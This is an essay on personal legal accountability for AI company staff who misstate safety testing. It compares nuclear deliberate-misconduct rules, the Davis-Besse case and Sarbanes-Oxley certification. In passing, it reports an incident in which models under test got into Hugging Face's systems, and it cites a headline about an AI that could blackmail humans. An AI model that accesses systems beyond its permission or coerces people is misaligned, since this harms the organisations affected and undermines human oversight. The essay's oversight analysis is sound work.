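# Individual Accountability of AI Company Staff for Misrepresenting Safety Practices

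## Who makes an AI company's safety statements, and what personal accountability would add

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish statements about how they test for dangerous abilities, which safeguards they run, and what happened when a safeguard failed. Regulators, investors and customers mostly take these statements on trust because the tests happen inside the company. When a statement is false, the AI laws passed so far mostly penalise the company, which is known as company-only liability. Individual accountability would also hold a person who works there, whether a chief executive or an engineer, responsible for the false statement.

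An invented case shows the difficulty. A developer has promised to run twelve dangerous-capability tests before it releases a new model. These tests check whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. With the release date close, the team runs only ten. In the model report, which it publishes alongside the model, the company says it finished all planned dangerous-capability tests before release. An evaluation engineer knows that two tests never ran. The head of safety saw a summary marked "complete". The chief executive approved the report for publication.

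These facts don't establish who wrote "complete" on the summary, whether the engineer told anyone about the gap, or whether the engineer read the sentence before it was published. The company published something false, but the person who knows it is false did not approve it, and the people with the power to stop it may not have known. Any rule that holds individuals accountable has to address this split between knowledge and authority.

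### The kinds of statement

The most general kind of safety statement is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, frameworks like these began as voluntary documents and then became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Both companies now keep a second document with regulators in mind. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework.

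A framework consists largely of promises, and a broken promise is not by itself a misstatement, meaning a statement that is false or misleads by omission. Anthropic's safety roadmap sets public goals that the company calls "not hard commitments". The company also describes its safeguards in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It promises either to keep its practice in line with those descriptions or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. So if the company drops a safeguard in September, the old description could stay on the public record until winter without any breach of the policy.

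Model reports, which the companies usually call system cards, mix facts with judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the evaluations the company ran before deployment and also judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) to be low. Anyone with access to the logs can check which tests ran. The risk rating is an opinion, which misleads only if the people behind it did not believe it or withheld facts that undercut it. The false sentence in the invented case is a checkable claim of fact, so it is about the easiest kind of misstatement to prove.

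Companies submit filings to authorities with legal powers, including those that enforce AI laws and financial regulators. Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that has 93 pages on risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. The risk section covers the same subjects as a model report, but it is for investors, and securities law has its own rules about misleading them.

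Incident notices differ from other safety statements because staff write them quickly, before they have all the facts. OpenAI had to account for one such incident after models under test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Errors in a first notice are often honest mistakes, but a company has less excuse if it learns the truth a week later and doesn't correct the notice.

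Executives also make safety statements in their own names, in testimony, interviews and posts. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a blog post on November 30, 2026, that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that no safety or security incident lay behind the delay, and that staff had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic's shares had begun trading earlier that month, so the post reached investors as well as people who follow AI safety. The speaker of such a statement is known, but may be repeating what a subordinate told them. Testimony under oath is also subject to perjury law.

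### Who drafts, who reviews, who approves

Anthropic's policy has the clearest chain of approval, but it applies to risk reports, not model reports. Under the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, internal subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on it; the colleagues are told to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two give final approval and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. They then share the decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors to the board. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily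 on the argument that other developers' models pose the same risks anyway.

OpenAI's framework centres on the decision to deploy a model. Before deployment, staff run automated evaluations on every model the framework covers and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report follows, and its authors should note any limitations in the information. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The panel makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the panel. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

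The procedure for public statements is much less detailed. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its results and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it sees a need, but the Preparedness Framework does not assign anyone to approve that text. Anthropic's policy also does not specify who approves a system card, although it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving deployment decisions. In the invented case, the head of safety and the chief executive would have well-defined roles in the decision to release the model but only a loosely defined role in producing the sentence about the tests.

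Nothing in the procedures and governance sections of Anthropic's policy or the disclosure and decision-making sections of OpenAI's framework requires anyone to sign a declaration that the published text is true. An executive who approves a report judges that the assessment is good enough to act on and that the report can be published, whereas one who attests to it declares that its contents are correct and so has to answer for how they know.

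The frameworks do have other checks that might have caught the false sentence:

- Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so people who know what really happened can read what the company claims.
- Staff at Anthropic can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI has a channel for raising concerns too. Both companies promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if a report holds up, and neither spells out what that means for the individual at fault.
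- About once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures. The reviewers look at procedure and not at whether the conclusions were right.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also contains a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment, and no rule about personal accountability could apply to Claude.

These arrangements change quickly, which matters to anyone who later has to decide whether a statement was true when the company made it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing version to the company's newest model. By November, OpenAI had added a safety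 review that a model must pass at each stage from training to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the panel's involvement is apparently not automatic.

### Certifying in advance, or punishing afterwards

Two proposals for personal accountability are often confused. One is a duty to certify. The law picks a signer, usually by job title, who must declare, before or when the statement is published, that it is accurate or that the company has met some duty. In the invented case, the chief executive or the head of safety would have to certify the sentence about the tests. A cautious signer would want someone lower down to sign an internal declaration first, which lawyers call a sub-certification. The duty is meant to work by having these requests passed down far enough to reach the engineer,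 who would then have to sign something false or tell somebody that two tests never ran.

A sanction for deliberate misstatement applies after the statement is made, whether or not anyone signed it. It covers anyone who knowingly made the false statement or caused someone else to make it, whatever their title. That could include the engineer if the engineer wrote "complete" on the summary, a product manager who asked for the word to go there, or a chief executive who knew it was false, but not a chief executive who honestly believed the summary.

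A rule against false statements does not cover an engineer who knew about the gap but said nothing and had no part in the summary or the report, unless the law adds a duty to speak up. A certification rule might cover that engineer, but only if someone senior asks for a sub-certification.

A legislature could require someone to sign a company's safety statements but penalize only the company if they are false, or it could punish individuals who lie without requiring signatures. If it does both, the signature helps show who vouched for a statement, but it does not show that the signer knew the statement was false.

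### Sanctions and burdens of proof

Sanctions against a person can be civil, administrative or criminal. In a civil case, a government lawyer or an injured party sues, and the usual outcome is a payment or a court order. American courts generally decide such cases on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. English courts call this the balance of probabilities. For some fraud claims, American courts require the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence. In an administrative case, the regulator may fine someone, withdraw a licence or bar the person from certain jobs, usually on the same more-likely-than-not standard, and the person can normally challenge the decision in court. In a criminal case, where prison is possible, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

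If emails make it about 70 per cent likely that the head of safety knew about the two missing tests, a civil court would find that the head of safety knew, but a criminal court should acquit. Courts avoid putting a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but 70 per cent falls well short of it.

### States of mind

Besides the burden of proof, which sets how sure the court must be, a rule has to specify what must be proved. For false statements, that is mainly what the person knew or should have known. Lawyers rank the possibilities from the most blameworthy to no blame at all.

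| State of mind | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Awareness, when making the statement, that it is false or incomplete | The engineer told the chief executive that two tests never ran, and the chief executive approved the report anyway. |
| Deliberate ignorance | Believing that a fact is probably true and taking steps to avoid confirming it | The head of safety thinks the team probably skipped some tests and tells the engineer not to send the logs. |
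| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a serious risk that the statement is false | The head of safety knows that earlier summaries claimed completion too soon, and passes this one on without checking. |
| Negligence | Failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, without needing any awareness of the error | The head of safety suspects nothing, but a careful person in that job would have compared the summary with the list of twelve tests. |
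| Strict liability | Responsibility for the false statement whatever the person knew and however careful they were | The chief executive made every sensible check, a colleague had forged the logs, and the chief executive is liable all the same. |

Small additions to the facts can make a person more or less culpable. In the original case, the head of safety only trusted a summary, which is negligence at most, and perhaps not even that if such summaries had always been reliable. If the head of safety remembered a conversation about an earlier summary that falsely said "complete", it could be recklessness. If the head of safety had given an instruction not to send the logs, it could be deliberate ignorance, which American criminal courts commonly treat as a form of knowledge.

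### Materiality

Most rules against false statements also require the misstatement to be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision of the regulator, investor or other person relying on it, so nobody has to prove that it actually changed the decision.

AI safety has no settled body of decisions about what counts as important in this sense, but Anthropic's policy contains something close to a test. The company treats a public risk report as "significantly redacted" if the cuts remove information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important in judging the overall risk, to the point where a reader could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. Anthropic wrote this test to decide when a report on its most capable models needs outside review, not to define a misstatement, but it is much like the test in securities law, with a safety researcher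 in place of a reasonable investor.

False claims about safety practices can vary widely in seriousness. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had fallen short of its own policy in several ways during the policy's first year. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. If it had instead claimed that everything was on time and complete, the claim about timing would have been false but probably immaterial. The claim about technique would have been more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

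The two skipped tests in the invented case could be material or immaterial. If they were the only tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, their absence is plainly material. If they repeated in French what two other tests had already measured in English, the company would argue that no regulator could have cared. The regulator might answer that it relied on the word "all" when it decided not to ask for the logs.

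## The nuclear rule on deliberate misconduct and the standard of knowledge it sets

Since 1991 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has had a rule that lets it act against individual employees who knowingly give false safety information. The rule applies regardless of an employee's job title or whether they signed anything, but the NRC must prove that the employee knew the information was false, which is hard to do. A federal jury convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager at a reactor in Ohio, of making false statements to the NRC. A panel of the NRC's own judges later heard the agency's case over the same statements and found that the agency had not proved he knew they were false.

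### Whom the rule covers and what it prohibits

The rule is section 50.5 of title 10, *Deliberate misconduct* (1998) in the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to companies that hold a reactor licence, companies applying for one, and the employees of both. It also applies to contractors, consultants, suppliers and their employees if they knowingly provide goods or services for the regulated work. None of these people may do either of the following:

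- engage in deliberate misconduct that causes the company to violate an NRC rule, order or licence condition, or that would have done so if nobody had detected it;
- deliberately submit information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in some respect material to the NRC.

The rule bans submitting false information to the company as well as to the NRC, so an engineer can break it by handing a manager a false test summary. If the AI developer in the invented case were a reactor operator, the rule would cover the engineer who wrote "complete" on the summary knowing that two tests never ran, provided the missing tests were material.

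The company has a separate, stricter duty to make everything it tells the NRC complete and accurate in all material respects. This duty has no intent requirement, so an honest but material error can put the company in violation even if the employee who made it has done nothing punishable.

The NRC makes some allowance for early and uncertain information. *Final Rule* (Callan, 1997), a paper from the agency's top staff official, explains that a submission openly described as incomplete is not deliberate misconduct if the sender acts in good faith on the best information available and corrects the submission later. The NRC also doesn't cite a company for a statement that was accurate when made but turned out wrong because of new information. A similar allowance would suit AI incident notices.

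Callan's paper also lists the sanctions. The NRC can issue an order against an individual, which may bar them from nuclear work, and a court can issue an injunction against anyone who violates it. Wilful violations of NRC rules and orders can be crimes. Callan was more cautious about fines, writing only that the Commission "may be able to" impose civil penalties on people who don't hold a licence. Prosecutors can also use the general federal law against false statements to the government, as they did with Geisen.

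### Breaking a company's own procedure

For the ban on causing a violation, the rule defines "deliberate misconduct" as an intentional act or omission that the person knows either would cause the company to violate an NRC requirement or breaks a requirement, procedure, instruction, contract, purchase order or policy of the company.

A person who knowingly breaks a company policy is liable only if the misconduct causes, or would have caused, a violation of an NRC requirement. But the person doesn't have to know about that requirement. A technician who skips a step in the plant's inspection procedure, knowing that the procedure requires it, can't avoid liability by saying that nobody explained the federal regulations.

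This matters for companies that write their own safety frameworks, because engineers are much more likely to know their employer's testing policy than the statute behind it. Suppose the law required an AI developer to follow its published framework, the framework promised the twelve tests, and a team leader who knew of the promise cancelled two of them to meet the release date. Under a copy of the nuclear rule, a regulator would only have to prove that the team leader knew about the promise. If the framework were voluntary, cancelling the tests would violate no binding requirement, and this part of the rule would not apply.

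The definition also covers omissions, so it could apply to an engineer who knew about the gap and said nothing. If the company's procedures required staff to report any test that did not run, silence would be a knowing breach, punishable if it led the company to give the regulator false information. Without such a procedure, the regulator would have to show that the engineer knew the silence would cause a violation.

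### From careless disregard to knowledge

In 1990 the NRC wanted a rule for individuals because someone fired from one plant for wilful misconduct could take a job at another without the NRC or the new employer knowing what had happened, according to the history in the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014).

The NRC's 1990 proposal covered people who knew their conduct was prohibited and people who showed "careless disregard" for whether it was. The agency uses that term for something close to recklessness, a callous indifference to one's responsibilities or the consequences of one's actions. The NRC said it would not use the rule against conscientious people who were merely negligent.

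Some commenters on the proposal feared that including careless disregard would deter people from working in the industry. The Commission responded by limiting the final 1991 rule to deliberate conduct, and predicted that the rule would cover roughly the same behaviour as the criminal law. The Geisen case later showed that this was wrong in one respect.

Careless disregard still counts as a form of wilfulness in nuclear enforcement, which can make a company's violation more serious. Reactor operators hold personal licences, and the NRC can act against them without finding deliberate misconduct. The knowledge standard therefore mainly protects engineers, managers and contractors who have no licence of their own.

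In 1998 the Commission extended the rule to applicants for licences and their staff and consultants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, had objected that this exceeded the agency's legal powers. Callan's paper gave the example of a quality-assurance programme submitted for approval with falsified data that hid a serious defect. Before the extension, someone who won approval this way could escape personal sanctions because no licence holder had broken a rule.

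### What Davis-Besse told the regulator

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) ran the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, where Geisen managed design engineering. The federal appeals court that reviewed his conviction described the case at length in an opinion that NRC staff (2010) attached to a filing.

The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. At Davis-Besse, 69 nozzles passed through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. White deposits had been building up on the lid for years, and staff attributed them to leaky joints above it. In 2001 engineers at a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the nozzles, which meant a nozzle could blow out of the lid. On August 3 the NRC told high-risk plants to describe their recent inspections, including anything that had blocked the view, and it wanted a full inspection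 by December 31. FENOC wanted to keep running until a refuelling shutdown planned for April 2002.

Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had cleaned the lid in 2000, wrote in the first draft of the inspection history that 95 per cent of the nozzles had been inspected. Another engineer, Prasoon Goyal, questioned the figure because so much acid was visible on the lid. Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". When Rodney Cook, the contractor coordinating the reply, asked what that meant, Siemaszko said 90 per cent, and Goyal objected again. In the letter it sent on September 4, FENOC stated that the narrow gap above the lid did not impede visual inspection, but did not mention that the deposits had kept staff from inspecting all the nozzles.

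Each letter had a "green sheet", a cover page for its writers and reviewers to sign. The sheets were effectively sub-certifications, and they listed Geisen as the manager responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the responses. He signed the September sheet for himself and on behalf of his supervisor. Goyal testified that he eventually signed, but was uncomfortable doing so because the letter overstated how thorough the inspections had been.

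On October 3, Geisen told the NRC in a conference call that staff had inspected 100 per cent of the lid. His supervisor later testified that Geisen realized this was true only of 1996 and decided to correct it in later submissions. FENOC gave lower numbers in a letter of October 17. At the trial, a government expert reviewed the inspection videos and counted again.

| Inspection | Nozzles "viewed", in FENOC's letter | Nozzles visible, in the expert's count | Visible well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
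|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 of 69 | 28 of 69 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 of 69 | 18 of 69 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 of 69 | 5 of 69 |

FENOC had claimed only that staff "viewed" the nozzles, so the fair comparison is between the first two columns of numbers. The gap is small for 1998 and large for 2000. On October 30 FENOC sent two more letters that repeated its table of nozzles. One included photographs, captioned by Geisen, that FENOC called representative, but they did not show the larger piles of acid.

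The NRC let the plant run until February 16, 2002. During the inspection that followed, staff discovered a cavity in the lid by chance when one of the cracked nozzles moved. The cavity was about the size of a football. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless lining about a quarter of an inch thick to hold in the reactor's coolant.

### The ban and the conviction

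On January 4, 2006, the NRC (2006) barred Geisen from all work under its licences for five years, effective immediately. If he returned to nuclear work in the five years after the ban, he would have to tell the agency about his first job and explain why it should trust him.

The order relied mostly on documents to show that he knew the truth. In June 2001 he had signed an internal memo acknowledging that leakage "did not permit the detailed inspection" of the nozzles. He had also reviewed a consultant's report that described deep deposits on the lid. In a March 2002 interview, he said that while reviewing the videos in August 2001, before the first letter, he had learned that the lid was not fully clean. The NRC could easily show that the statements were material, because it had relied on them in part when it let the reactor keep running.

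A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook the same month. Prosecutors had offered Geisen a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would hold off charges if he admitted knowingly causing false statements. He refused. At trial he accepted that the statements were false but said that he had not known this when they were made and had not meant to deceive anyone. Whether he had watched the inspection videos before he wrote the captions was important to the case. He testified that he had not. An NRC investigator, relying on handwritten notes of a 2002 interview, testified that Geisen had told him he viewed them in August 2001.

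The judge told the jurors that they could convict Geisen if he knew the statements were false or had been deliberately ignorant, but not if he had only been careless, negligent or foolish. They convicted him on three of five counts, in a general verdict that did not specify whether they had found knowledge or deliberate ignorance. They convicted him on the counts for the two October 30 letters but not on the count for the October 17 letter, even though the later letters repeated its table. The judge called it a close case. He sentenced Geisen to three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service, and banned him from nuclear work during the probation.

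The same jury acquitted Cook. A separate jury convicted Siemaszko on three counts. He argued on appeal that the evidence was insufficient, but the appeals court found it sufficient in *United States v. Siemaszko* (Gibbons, 2010). Goyal and three other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements. The company had fired Goyal and Siemaszko in 2002 over their part in the misleading letters. Goyal had raised objections, but they did not save his job once he had signed off on the letters.

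The appeals court upheld Geisen's conviction on July 15, 2010, with one judge dissenting in part, and held that the evidence supported either state of mind. Geisen then asked the Supreme Court to review the instruction on deliberate ignorance. The government argued that the instruction was proper in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer, 2010), and the Court declined to hear the case.

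### Why the NRC lost its own case

Geisen had also challenged the ban. After his conviction, the NRC's staff argued that collateral estoppel prevented him from disputing the facts. This doctrine can stop a person from contesting in a civil case what a criminal court has already decided. The majority of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, the panel hearing the challenge, refused to apply it because the jury might have convicted him for deliberate ignorance, while the NRC's rule required actual knowledge.

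The staff therefore had to prove its case from scratch. It needed only to show that Geisen more likely than not knew the statements were false, but in August 2009 the Board found that the staff had not shown this. The Commission upheld that decision on August 27, 2010, six weeks after the appeals court had upheld the conviction.

In its 2014 notice the NRC called the result an anomaly and blamed the gap between the two standards. But the two sets of decision-makers may have just judged the evidence differently, as Ginsberg (2014) argued for the Nuclear Energy Institute in *NEI Comments on Proposed Changes to Deliberate Misconduct and Immediate Effectives Rules*. She pointed out that the agency's lawyers had repeatedly argued that Geisen actually knew, and that the Board had found no evidence of the kind that suggests deliberate ignorance. His defence was that he believed what he submitted.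 If he did, he was not deliberately ignorant either, because deliberate ignorance requires believing that a statement is probably false.

Adding deliberate ignorance to the rule might therefore not have changed how the Board read the evidence. But it would have let the staff win by relying on the conviction, without having to persuade the Board about what Geisen knew.

The order had been in force for more than three and a half years when the Board ruled. One of its judges, Farrar, wrote that immediate bans could be "career death sentences", and the majority criticised the staff for routinely citing public safety without explaining the danger in the particular case. Geisen later sought his legal fees from the government. In that dispute, according to the NRC, he produced an indemnification agreement with FENOC. In such agreements, an employer promises to cover an employee's costs.

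### The proposal on deliberate ignorance

In February 2014, the Commission responded by proposing to add deliberate ignorance to the rule, using a definition from *Global-Tech*, a 2011 Supreme Court patent case.

Six people and organisations commented on the change, and five opposed it: the Nuclear Energy Institute, an association of criminal defence lawyers, the industry group STARS Alliance and two law firms. Their main objection was that investigators would confuse deliberate ignorance with carelessness. With hindsight, almost any manager who missed a warning sign can seem to have chosen not to investigate it. The opponents also argued that one case in nearly 25 years didn't justify a new rule and that the law was unsettled, because the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, had not fully accepted that deliberate ignorance amounts to knowledge. The lone supporter thought the proposed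 wording distinguished deliberate ignorance clearly enough from carelessness, but he asked for worked examples.

Ginsberg also predicted that company officers would start documenting why they believed every unverified piece of information, which would greatly enlarge internal files without making plants safer. The Commission dropped the proposal, so nobody has been able to test this prediction. Some of the extra records might have been useful as evidence, since the case against Geisen depended on memos, emails and an investigator's notes.

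The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (October 2015) left the rule unchanged, mostly for practical reasons. To show deliberate ignorance, the Commission's staff would have to prove what a person privately believed. They already worked with two categories, actual knowledge and all other forms of wilfulness. Adding deliberate ignorance as a third would slow them down, though it differed from careless disregard only in degree. The Commission also expected that evidence of deliberate ignorance would usually help to prove actual knowledge, so the distinction would affect few cases.

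The Commission rejected several of the industry's other arguments. It thought deliberate ignorance was well established in federal law and that its own wording correctly distinguished it from carelessness. It did not decide whether the change would discourage people from working in the nuclear industry. Its decision is therefore only weak evidence against using deliberate ignorance elsewhere. A regulator without the NRC's existing categories, or one that expects managers to avoid written records of what they know, could reasonably weigh the drawbacks differently.

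The 2026 rules for new reactors keep this knowledge standard. Section 53.050, also titled *Deliberate misconduct* in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the two prohibitions and the definition. It extends them to companies that hold or seek approval for a standard reactor design, and to those companies' employees.

### What would transfer to AI

Much of the wording would suit an AI law. The nuclear rule covers junior staff and outside contractors, which would matter for AI companies that hire others to test their models. It also covers false reports to a manager, which may be how the error in the invented case began. The rule separates the company's duty to be accurate from the employee's duty not to lie, so the company can be at fault even when nobody can prove what individual employees knew.

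An AI law based on the nuclear rule would need at least one major change in wording, because the nuclear ban on false information covers submissions to the regulator or to companies in the industry, but not statements to the public. An AI developer's model report is mainly a public document. A law that copied the ban word for word could punish an engineer for deceiving the head of safety but miss an executive who knowingly put the same falsehood in the published report, unless the company also submitted that report to the regulator.

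The rule also relies on the licence. FENOC needed the NRC's agreement to keep its reactor running past December, so it was obvious which decision the false statements could influence. AI developers in the United States don't need a licence to release a model, so a regulator might have to argue about what it would have done if it had known the truth. The licence also makes an industry ban possible, because "NRC-licensed activities" is a category that employers can identify. An AI law would have to define the prohibited work, including whether a person barred from safety testing at a large developer could still do it at a university lab or at a start-up that adapts other companies' models.

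The NRC also has its own investigators, who spent sixteen months on Davis-Besse before issuing their report. Even before that, the NRC could require FENOC to answer precise questions in writing and under oath. It had asked specifically what had limited the inspections, so leaving out the acid was plainly an omission. AI developers mostly decide what a model report covers, which makes it much harder to call one incomplete. An AI regulator could come closer to the NRC's position by requiring each developer to say which planned tests it had not run.

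Finally, the ban on causing a violation has no effect without binding requirements to violate. A law that made developers follow their own frameworks would supply those requirements, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer could replace "we will run these twelve tests" with "we will run appropriate tests", and nobody at the company could then knowingly break a promise to run all twelve. Companies can also revise their frameworks quickly, as Anthropic has done. Nuclear companies have less freedom to change their commitments because the NRC sets many of the requirements itself and reviews and approves some of their safety programmes. An AI law could limit the problem by setting a minimum list of tests, or by requiring developers to follow the version of the framework in force when testing began.

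## Officer certification in finance, cybersecurity and online safety law

Certification laws make a named person responsible for a company's statement before anyone knows whether it is false. The table compares a US law on company reports, a New York rule on cybersecurity at financial firms, and a British law on what online services tell their regulator.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | New York cybersecurity rule (amended 2023) | Online Safety Act (UK, 2023) |
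|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer | A senior manager the company names to the regulator |
| What they assert | The report is accurate as far as they know, and they have checked the company's controls | The company materially complied last year, or it did not | Nothing; the company answers the regulator's questions |
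| On what basis | Their own review of the report and the controls | Documents that demonstrate compliance | The manager must take all reasonable steps to prevent an offence |
| If it is false | Civil action, or prison if they knew | Mostly penalties for the company | Up to two years in prison for the manager |

### What officers sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2010), covers companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify in each annual and quarterly report that:

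- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact whose absence would make it misleading;
- as far as they know, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects;
- they are responsible for internal controls, designed them so that material information reaches the signers, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and gave their conclusions in it;
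- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls;
- they have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation, including any fixes.

Only the declarations about the accuracy of the report and its financial information depend on what the officer knows. A chief executive whose staff have deceived them can sign both honestly. The rest mostly concern what the signers did, such as reviewing the report, so a chief executive who never opened it has made a false declaration even if every figure is right. A commentary on FindLaw interprets the duty to review strictly and advises signers to make sure they have read and understood the entire filing.

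The declaration about controls makes it harder for executives to plead ignorance. Under a similar AI law, the chief executive in the hypothetical case would also have had to certify that the company had a system for reporting skipped tests to senior management. If no such system existed, that declaration would be false even though the chief executive believed the statement about the tests.

The duty to disclose weaknesses would need more adaptation. A finance chief knows which auditors and committee to tell. An AI law would have to specify who must be told when an evaluation process is broken, and give them enough access and expertise to act.

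The certificate covers more than accounts. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, the 2002 rule that implemented section 302, has officers certify "the financial and other information" in these reports. The SEC also required companies to maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for gathering and reporting the information their filings must contain. If an annual report describes how a company tests its AI models, the certificate covers that description too.

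### Criminal penalties and the Scrushy acquittal

Section 906 of the Act requires another certificate, which carries criminal penalties. According to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the same two officers must certify that each periodic report containing financial statements fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and twenty years.

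Both offences require knowledge, so a careless signer commits neither. The section does not define wilfulness. American courts often interpret the word in criminal statutes to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate will usually know that doing so is unlawful.

Richard Scrushy, who founded and ran the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud that inflated the company's earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him. Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him and were lying to get lighter sentences. In June 2005, a federal jury in Alabama acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts, including false certification.

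To prove what Scrushy knew, the prosecutors had relied heavily on witnesses with an interest in blaming him. In 2009 an Alabama judge in a civil suit brought on behalf of shareholders found that he had known about the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Scrushy has continued to deny it. The civil case had both a lower burden of proof and a different decision-maker, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the different outcomes.

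### SEC v. Jensen and pay recovery without personal fault

The SEC can bring a civil case over a false section 302 certificate, but the courts have not settled what the officer must have known. In the leading case, filed in 2011, the SEC sued Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and former finance chief of Basin Water, a defunct water-treatment company. According to the opinions by Clifton and Bea (2016) in *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen*, the agency alleged that the two men took part in a scheme to report millions of dollars in revenue that the company never realized. The trial court ruled for both men, and the SEC appealed.

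The appeals court held that officers break the SEC's certification rule by signing a false certificate, not only by failing to sign one. Officers may not sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate", according to the passage JD Supra quotes. The majority did not decide what state of mind a violation requires, though it cited another appeals court's view that rules of this kind need no proof of intent. Judge Bea, writing separately, would have required knowledge or at least recklessness, as Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement* explains.

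The court sent the case back for a new trial without establishing that either man had done wrong. The decision leaves open whether a negligent signer can be liable in the states the court covers, which include California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A chief executive who relied on the summary marked "complete" might have had a sufficient basis for certifying if earlier summaries had been reliable and someone routinely checked them against the logs.

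*Jensen* also dealt with section 304. Under that section, if misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonus and incentive or share-based pay they received in the twelve months after the company first issued the faulty document, plus any profits from selling the company's shares in that period. They must repay even if the misconduct was not theirs. SEC Actions' *SEC Position on SOX 304 Clawbacks Adopted by Ninth Circuit* identifies *Jensen* as the first federal appeals court decision to accept this reading, which trial courts had already adopted. Basin Water restated its 2006 and 2007 accounts after both men had left.

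Section 304 therefore applies without proof of what the officer knew. Penalizing an officer without proof of fault is easier to justify here than with prison or a career ban, because the officer loses only money gained from the job or the company's shares. An AI law could copy this by recovering release bonuses when misconduct forces a company to correct a model report, but executives would then have a reason to resist corrections. Executives have the same reason to resist correcting company accounts, although outside auditors can press for a restatement. AI developers may have nobody who can press them in this way.

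### Sub-certification

Many companies adopted sub-certification, which Sarbanes-Oxley does not require, so that their senior officers would have something to rely on. Before a quarterly report goes out, division heads and finance managers sign internal letters stating that the figures they supplied are accurate and that they have reported any control failures. A committee collects the letters and follows up on any exceptions, and the top officers then sign.

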